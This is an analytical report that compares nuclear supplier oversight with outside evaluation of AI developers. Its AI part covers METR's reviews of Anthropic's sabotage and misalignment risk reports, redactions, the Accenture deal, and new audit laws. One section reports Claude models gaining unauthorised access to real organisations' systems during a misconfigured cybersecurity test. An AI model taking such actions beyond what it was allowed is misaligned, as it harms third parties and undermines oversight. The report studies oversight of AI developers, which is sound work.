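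Nuclear operators that buy from the same supplier share the work of auditing it through the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), a group of nuclear power companies. A team drawn from several companies and led by one member audits the supplier, usually about every three years, and all the members can use the report. Each operator must still decide whether the audit covered the products it buys. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff observe some of these audits to judge how well the auditors work.

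Sharing audits saves the supplier from answering the same questions repeatedly, and a joint team can include specialists that a small operator lacks. But if the team misses something, every operator that relies on its report misses it too. The FAA had a similar problem when it approved repair stations based on airlines' audits. Having NRC staff observe the auditors is a sensible precaution, though they observe only a sample of the audits.

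An approved supplier still has to show that the valve works. It tests a sample under the heat, radiation and shaking the valve might face in an accident. For important manufacturing steps, the contract can set a hold point, where work stops until the operator's inspector has seen it. Plant staff then check the delivered valve against the order and test it again after installation.

Two years later, the valve maker discovers that it heat-treated a batch of springs incorrectly. A separate regulation, Part 21, applies directly to the company and requires it to evaluate the fault within 60 days or send the NRC an interim report. If the fault could create a substantial safety hazard, the staff must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report, and can be fined personally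 for knowingly failing to notify the agency.

A valve maker that does not know what its valve does in each plant cannot tell whether a weak spring is dangerous. The NRC explained in a statement on the costs of the rule that such a supplier can leave the evaluation to its customers, but must tell them about the fault. This is a good arrangement because the supplier knows which batch is faulty and the operator knows what would happen if the valve failed.

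NRC inspectors can also visit the valve maker, although they inspect only a small share of suppliers in any year. If they find a breach of Part 21, they can issue a notice of violation. Appendix B binds the supplier through its contract with the operator, so inspectors issue a notice of nonconformance instead if the supplier fails to meet it.

### How an ordinary part becomes a nuclear one

Some manufacturers will never set up a nuclear quality programme, so the only suitable relay for an operator may be one sold to factories. The operator can still use it after dedication, which the eCFR defines as a process for getting reasonable assurance that a commercial part will perform its safety function. The manufacturer, the operator or a third firm can carry out the dedication.

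An engineer first works out what the relay must do in an accident and which of its properties matter. It may have to switch at low voltage, carry a certain current and keep working during an earthquake. The engineer then verifies these "critical characteristics" by inspection, testing or analysis. If tests on the delivered part are not enough, the engineer can also survey the manufacturer's controls, watch production or examine the part's performance record. If the relay passes, the rules treat it as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

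According to the eCFR, whoever dedicates the relay becomes responsible for evaluating and reporting defects in it, and must keep records that an auditor can check. The manufacturer may not know that its relay is in a reactor. It could switch to a cheaper plastic without changing the part number, and the new relay could pass an electrical test but fail in heat. Dedication therefore depends heavily on the engineer, who has to know which properties to test and consider whether a familiar part has changed.

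### Lies, retaliation and contractors' staff

The US rule on deliberate misconduct would cover a firm in Hitachi's position after TEPCO's rigged leak test. It applies to the operator and to contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, consultants and their employees. They may not deliberately cause a violation, or knowingly give the NRC, an operator or another contractor false or incomplete information that matters to the NRC. A laboratory that forged a cable test, as happened in South Korea, would break the rule even if it had never dealt with the NRC. But the rule punishes only deliberate acts, so it would not apply to an inspector who carelessly signed for a bad weld.

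Another rule bars operators, contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees for raising safety concerns. It protects someone who reports a possible violation to the NRC or to an employer, or who refuses to take part in an illegal practice. An employee who is punished has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can separately fine the operator or the contractor. Employers may not use employment contracts or settlements to stop people from going to the NRC.

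These protections are stronger than the ones Kei Sugaoka had in Japan, but they protect employees rather than the firms they work for. An operator annoyed by a testing company's findings could give the next contract to a competitor, and it would be hard to prove why.

### What a British operator must know for itself

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. One requires the operator to keep adequate staff and money for safe operation, and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. Under ONR's guidance for its inspectors, meeting this condition for contracted work requires the operator to be an intelligent customer, unlike the Nimrod project team.

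An intelligent customer knows why it needs a contractor and what the job must achieve for safety, and it reviews the result technically before accepting it. The operator's staff do not need to be able to do every calculation, but they should be able to recognise an implausible answer and ask how the contractor reached it.

The guidance treats this as a quality of the whole organisation, so several people can each contribute part of the knowledge. The operator has to keep some things in-house. Its own staff should understand the plant's hazards, design and safety case, and should control how the plant runs. They should also make sure that contractors know how their work affects nuclear safety, which many workers at Olkiluoto did not.

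Each operator lists the posts and skills it needs in a document called a nuclear baseline. An inspector can compare the baseline with the current staff to find vacancies and jobs that depend on a single expert, and ask what happens when that expert retires. The inspector can also choose one contract and trace it from specification to acceptance, interviewing the staff who oversaw it. An inspector on the Nimrod project could have asked whether anyone on the project team had read BAE Systems' reports.

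Appendix B has no equally direct requirement. It specifies training, supervision and audits, but an operator can produce the required records without understanding the product well. The UK approach deals better with that weakness but is harder to enforce. An inspector can easily establish that an audit is overdue, but people may reasonably disagree about whether three engineers know enough about a control system. An operator can also fill every post with people who do not ask difficult questions.

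### Counterfeit parts in American reactors

In February 2022 the NRC's inspector general published an audit and the *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items*. According to the audit, people had told the inspector general's office that most if not all US nuclear plants contained counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect parts, that the NRC had lowered its standards for dealing with them, and that it had failed to act on earlier allegations. E&E News reported the inspector general's conclusion that the NRC's oversight was not adequate to keep counterfeit or defective parts out.

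The counterfeit parts included the shaft of an emergency water pump, temperature sensors that detect a broken steam line, and breaker switches meant to prevent fires, according to Insurance Journal's *Inspector General Says Counterfeit Parts in Nuclear Plants Raise Safety Concerns* (2022). The article also mentions more than 100 incidents that the Department of Energy identified in a single year, but it describes these as incidents in the department's own reactors, so they are poor evidence of how common counterfeits are in commercial plants.

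The inspector general had too little information to identify specific safety hazards. The NRC might also be underestimating the number of counterfeits, since it does not require operators to report all of them. Part 21 covers defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. If staff find a fake bearing on delivery and send it back, the NRC may never learn of it, even though the same seller may be supplying other plants.

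Operators who apply Appendix B properly should catch many counterfeit parts, though forged certificates can still get past them, as happened in South Korea. Requiring operators to report every confirmed fake, including those that never left the warehouse, would add some work but give all operators an earlier warning.

Nine days after the special inquiry, Daniel Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked staff to act on the findings. He later reported back to the inspector general in *Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry*. The NRC had already issued guidance meant to make the industry more aware of the problem, as Zhang (2022) told a meeting that June in *Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items*.

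### Suppliers who would rather sell elsewhere

Companies have long complained that these rules drive suppliers away. A petitioner whose concerns were addressed in a 1995 NRC rule argued that Part 21's provisions on commercial parts discouraged firms from keeping nuclear quality programmes, and that some firms refused to supply operators at all. The petitioner thought this might make plants less safe. The NRC acknowledged in its *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012) that the rule lacked guidance on evaluating and reporting defects, so the agency was responsible for at least some of the difficulty.

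The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2025), the US industry's trade association, similarly blamed supply chain problems on plant closures and the expense of quality programmes. It proposed ISO 9001, a general quality standard, as an alternative. The industry would benefit from cheaper rules, but its argument about costs is plausible. A valve maker that sells two valves a year to nuclear plants has to spread the cost of audits and records over those two sales. If plants closed and it sold fewer valves, its cost per valve would rise even if the rules stayed the same.

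Having fewer specialist suppliers would also affect safety. Operators would have to qualify more ordinary parts for safety use or buy from unfamiliar sellers. They would then rely more on their own engineers and could find it harder to keep out counterfeits. But relaxing the rules would not help if it brought in firms as inexperienced as some of those at Olkiluoto.

### A lighter rule for repeat designs

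In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. The agency proposed a reactor rule on 1 July 2026, Power Magazine reported. The rule would keep Appendix B but add a voluntary alternative, Appendix T, for companies that build a copy of a reactor already in operation.

| | Appendix B | Proposed Appendix T |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants can use it | First and later plants of any design | Later plants whose safety equipment, and the way it is made, match the first |
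| Main requirements | 18 criteria | 11 criteria, plus rules for software |
| Model | US rule written in 1970 | ISO 19443, an international standard for nuclear suppliers |
| Operator must check and audit suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| NRC inspects suppliers | Yes | May stop |

Appendix T, the alternative to Appendix B, would address some fair complaints. NRC staff list objections that Appendix B is inflexible, does not explicitly cover digital systems and is unfamiliar to many suppliers. Appendix T would let operators match the strictness of their checks to the importance of each part. It would also keep assessors independent and require operators to pass their quality requirements on to suppliers.

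The riskiest change is that the NRC may stop inspecting suppliers. The agency argues that it needs these inspections for a first plant because the detailed design and procedures are often unfinished when it reviews the application. For a later copy, the design is complete and the NRC has already overseen how the parts are made. But an old inspection cannot show that a factory is still doing the work properly, and no design review could have revealed the cooling fault that ruined four of Olkiluoto 3's forgings.

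The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, were more favourable. Their *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) found Appendix T an adequate substitute for Appendix B and suggested allowing first plants to use it too, so that suppliers would not have to run two quality programmes. The burden on suppliers is a real concern. Caputo, in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, had earlier opposed separate quality requirements for a new licensing route because they would burden suppliers that already followed Appendix B. But the NRC's reason for ending supplier inspections depends on having a first plant to learn from. If first plants can use Appendix T, the NRC should continue to inspect their suppliers.

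The committee also warned that making such broad changes so quickly could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists another planned rule that would rescind functions of the committee itself. It gives February 2027 for the final reactor rule and March 2027 for a separate rule on licensing and oversight. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 21 among the regulations that the licensing and oversight rule affects.

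So far, the overhaul has left responsibility with the companies. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets them support their applications with tests from demonstration reactors built by the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. After receiving 136 sets of comments, the agency clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

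The regulator may have fewer chances to see how operators exercise that responsibility. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that changes to the NRC's routine inspection programme in 2026 reflect cuts of about 38 percent in resources for safety inspections and 50 percent for security. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the agency had adequately assessed the combined effect of 27 rule changes on safety and independent oversight. The combined effect matters for suppliers because, if the NRC stops visiting some of their factories, it will depend more on operators' audits and will need inspectors at the plants to check the quality of those audits.

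## Outside evaluators at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A US nuclear plant has to admit inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but AI developers have mostly been free to decide whether outsiders may examine their models. When they agree, a contract settles what the outsiders can see and publish. These contracts have changed quickly. In 2023 an evaluator might get a brief trial of a model before its release. By October 2026 one group of evaluators had company computers and workspace at a developer.

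That group was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It started inside another research organisation and became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. METR usually discloses the terms it works under, and its dealings with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are the best documented.

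### From testing the model to reviewing the company's argument

METR did its first tests under confidentiality agreements and did not think it had enough access for a proper evaluation. A tester who sees only the finished model also has to guess how the company trained it. METR therefore gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an "assurance checklist" to answer before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Readers could not fully judge this because METR's published evaluation left out some details of the checklist. METR's Lucas Sato said that the evaluation also left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

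Another weakness of testing a model just before release is that the developer's staff may already have been using it for months. METR argued in January 2025 that such tests were not an adequate way to manage risk. In October 2025 it published its first review of a risk report, a document in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports have much the same purpose as the safety case for the Nimrod.

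Anthropic gave METR the full text of that first report and the redacted public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. But METR's staff acknowledged that they had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that the process would be unreliable if a developer were trying to cheat.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in another of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR noticed that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR still thought that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

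METR (2026) was harsher in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to a staff survey that Anthropic cited, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

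That report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether the company was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This is a gap in the method, because a reviewer can question a redaction but may have nothing to question when the company leaves evidence out of the report entirely.

### Four developers and a quiet way out

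METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered four developers. The companies gave METR access to non-public information, and some of the reporting stayed private. METR needed a company's approval to publish non-public evidence, and a company could drop out without any public announcement.

The option to leave quietly probably made it easier to persuade cautious companies to take part, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. If a company had withdrawn after seeing a critical draft, the public would have read a report on the remaining companies without knowing that one had left. By contrast, an airline that fails an FAA inspection cannot have itself removed from the FAA's records.

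METR admitted that its need for good relations with the developers had shaped some of its choices. Unlike QinetiQ, which relied on the Ministry of Defence for revenue, METR takes no money from developers, but it cannot do this sort of work unless they invite it back.

### Veto and redaction at Anthropic

METR has worked at Anthropic under two sets of terms and published reports under both within about two weeks in autumn 2026.

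| | Review of 20 October | Embedded access, announced 15 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Roughly the tools and systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Internal data, and about 15 interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction but no veto | Redaction of non-public information |
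| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Depends on the report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's October review examined what Anthropic's August risk report said about misaligned behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

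A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they are writing. There is little sign of that here. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version of the report left out. It is not known whether any company has used a veto to suppress a review, because a suppressed review would not be public.

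By the time this review came out, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the access went to a team of six and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic kept the right to redact information from the published report, saying that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and that others, such as how much computing power it uses for training, were commercially sensitive.

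METR's team is there to assess risk, which is a better start than ValuJet made with its representatives at SabreTech.

### What METR found, and what it could not print

In its assessment of 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and internal AI use.

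METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI.

The best public support for the estimate is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. By that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The public numbers support some acceleration, but they do not establish that the rate has doubled.

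The rest of the case is harder to check. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

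Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing a training method that makes dangerous models arrive sooner could do real harm. But the same information is valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so a company that cared only about profit would have redacted much the same passages.

METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. This made the redactions a bigger problem than if they had hidden a single clear measurement, because readers had to trust METR to interpret the evidence well, not just to report it honestly.

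The arrangement is still clearly better than what happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where nothing in the altered inspection report showed that anything had been deleted. Readers of METR's assessment know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, so a legislature or regulator would know what to ask for.

The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which AI-driven progress is considered fast enough to need extra care under the company's safety policy.

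### Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays

METR is unusual in refusing money from the companies it examines. Anthropic's other large appointment looks more like an ordinary commercial contract. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic hired the global consultancy Accenture to provide embedded evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The evaluators will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess whether the models behave as intended. They are also supposed to observe models during training, follow decisions about them, and talk directly to employees.

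Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. This money is not the fee for evaluating Claude. *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, described the companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. Accenture's shares rose 7 percent in extended trading after the announcement.

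Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture and, when announcing the arrangement, acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission does not reduce Accenture's interest in keeping a customer.

The fee may not be the main conflict of interest. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture expanded an existing partnership by forming a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by persuading companies to use a product that it also evaluates, and a report that Claude was unsafe could make those sales harder. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic,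 OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it does not depend on Claude alone. It is also so large that losing Anthropic as a client would hardly threaten it, whereas a small testing firm might not survive the loss. That protects the company more than the managers who run the Anthropic account.

A month after appointing Accenture, Anthropic said that evaluators should have expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how close a tie must be to count as dependence. This would be easier to judge if the two companies published what Accenture earns from evaluating Claude and from selling services based on Claude, and whether the same managers are responsible for both.

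When Anthropic announced the partnership, it wrote, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility," which is the same principle of retained responsibility found in aviation and nuclear power. The statement is useful to have on record, though it is easier to make before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic noted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, so the two companies will have to work out most of this between themselves.

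### When the test itself causes the harm

An outside evaluator can create a danger as well as miss one. During cybersecurity evaluations built by one of Anthropic's partners, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems on four occasions. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the open internet. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

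Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

As with ValuJet 592, the safety work itself created the hazard. The partner built the faulty environment, but the models belonged to Anthropic, and for months the company did not notice that its tests were reaching real systems. Anthropic took responsibility for telling the affected organisations. The request from METR, a second outside group, also helped, but only by accident, because METR had not been looking for a fourth incident.

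### METR's money, staff and secrets

Donations pay for most of METR's work. The donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by their employees, at least for frontier companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

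Developers give METR a lot of free tokens, the units they use to bill for their models. At Anthropic, METR used them mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are less of a worry than fees because METR's staff can't take them as pay, but evaluations would become much more expensive if a developer stopped providing them.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The November assessment was small by comparison. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, not counting Anthropic's staff time. Money probably doesn't limit this kind of evaluation. METR lists 27 technical staff, and six people with access to Anthropic is a large share of a group that size. If every frontier developer invited METR in on the same terms, it would have to refuse some of them or send less experienced people.

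An evaluator with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Like a repair station that works for rival airlines, METR may know the secrets of several competitors, so a serious leak could persuade all of them to withdraw access.

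### Whether the companies act on it

Reviews change what Anthropic writes. After criticism of its February risk report, the company planned revisions, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. METR recommended that people read the original, which described the report as Anthropic first wrote it. That was a sensible precaution, because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes before anyone learned of them.

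It is harder to tell whether reviews change what the company does. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR wrote that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. But it said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current ones. METR may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have been about to announce it anyway. Even if METR was the cause, acknowledging the threshold matters less than whether Anthropic then changes how it trains and uses its models.

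### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so a dispute at OpenAI matters to all of them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press.

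The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

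Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something a policy forbids, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people who annoy it. The public evidence does not settle which happened. METR published the results of another project at OpenAI on 22 October, so the dispute did not end all their work together.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff now have cause to be careful about what they tell METR. Their doubts could go unheard, as Boeing unit members' doubts about MCAS did. An embedded evaluator may learn little if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking. Developers could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. This would also protect the company's secrets, since employees would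 know in advance what not to disclose.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

The critic SE Gyges titled an essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Anthropic chose METR, agreed on the terms with it and decided which evidence the public would see. Anthropic could presumably also end the arrangement, and METR has admitted that it takes its relations with developers into account.

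The November assessment is also weaker evidence of METR's independence than it seems. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. That is alarming to people who worry about losing control of AI, but it is not obviously bad news for a company that had filed to go public. METR's criticism of the risk reports is better evidence that it is willing to displease Anthropic, because investors are unlikely to be impressed by an argument that METR calls inadequate.

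The case for deep access is that outsiders could not have learned as much without it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. He argues that results from unreleased models made that position untenable. He also reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so access to internal data seems to have changed the evaluators' minds.

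Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. I would be slower to accept that so many were necessary.

 

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had set a higher standard a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets developers learn from each other's safety work, brings in scientists who do not profit from faster progress, and helps outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She expected some redactions, but the November assessment falls well short of her standard because the missing evidence was what METR had found most informative.

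Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks outsiders should investigate the important questions themselves and produce new evidence. She has an interest in this conclusion, since it describes what METR does. But the Nimrod case supports it, because checking the paperwork alone would not have exposed the errors about the hot pipe.

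METR is therefore more useful as a source of evidence than as a restraint on Anthropic. It found things that outsiders could not have found and publicly criticized the company, but it relied on Anthropic's permission for much of what it saw and published. One remedy would be for someone with legal powers to read the unredacted assessment, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get the missing evidence to legislators without giving it to competitors, provided Congress kept it confidential. But while access remains voluntary, a subpoena might also make other developers less willing to let evaluators see such evidence.

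## Laws, standards and proposals for outside AI evaluation

METR could examine Anthropic from the inside in 2026 because Anthropic invited it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Other US rules leave developers much more freedom, and the European Union relies on both legal powers and voluntary commitments.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and became law in July 2026.

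Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

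This kind of audit, called a compliance review, compares what a developer promised with what it did. An auditor can usually tell whether a developer ran a promised test, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. But the act lists the topics a framework must cover without specifying how strict it must be. If a developer set its own thresholds too high, an auditor could correctly find it compliant even though its models are dangerous.

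Under the act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers the money a consultancy like Accenture earns by helping other firms adopt the developer's models. The act also does not stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one the following year.

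The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies.

The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each redaction and give the reason for it as far as it can. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and the act gives them no express right to the full text. This is a serious weakness, since Japan's regulator made little progress on TEPCO's cracks until it saw the contractor's own copies. But the developer must keep the unredacted report until five years after it withdraws the model, so a court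 could presumably order it to hand the report over.

A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine is a weak deterrent, and bad publicity may be a stronger one.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were written for company accounts, and AI safety has little comparable. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise it needs.

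### Disclosure without audits in California and New York

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates pushed for audit requirements in both states, but the final laws left them out.

In other respects the three laws are very similar. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and must send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a payments industry news site.

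These duties bind the developer, and each state's attorney general can seek fines. Private citizens generally cannot enforce the laws, though Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that California lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. That protection matters more in a state without audits, because employees may be the only people who know that a published report is wrong.

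### The European Union's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own tests. They are exempt in some cases, for example if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not make clear what that means in practice, so companies and evaluators still have to negotiate it.

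Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest AI equivalent to the FAA's right to inspect a repair station at any time, although the Commission, unlike the FAA, needs a reason.

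### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord commits the companies to four layers of control. They will monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

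Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also doubted that outside inspection would work, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. It also states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), so a company that hires an auditor is still responsible for safety.

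In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first committee meetings may therefore happen before any audit is complete.

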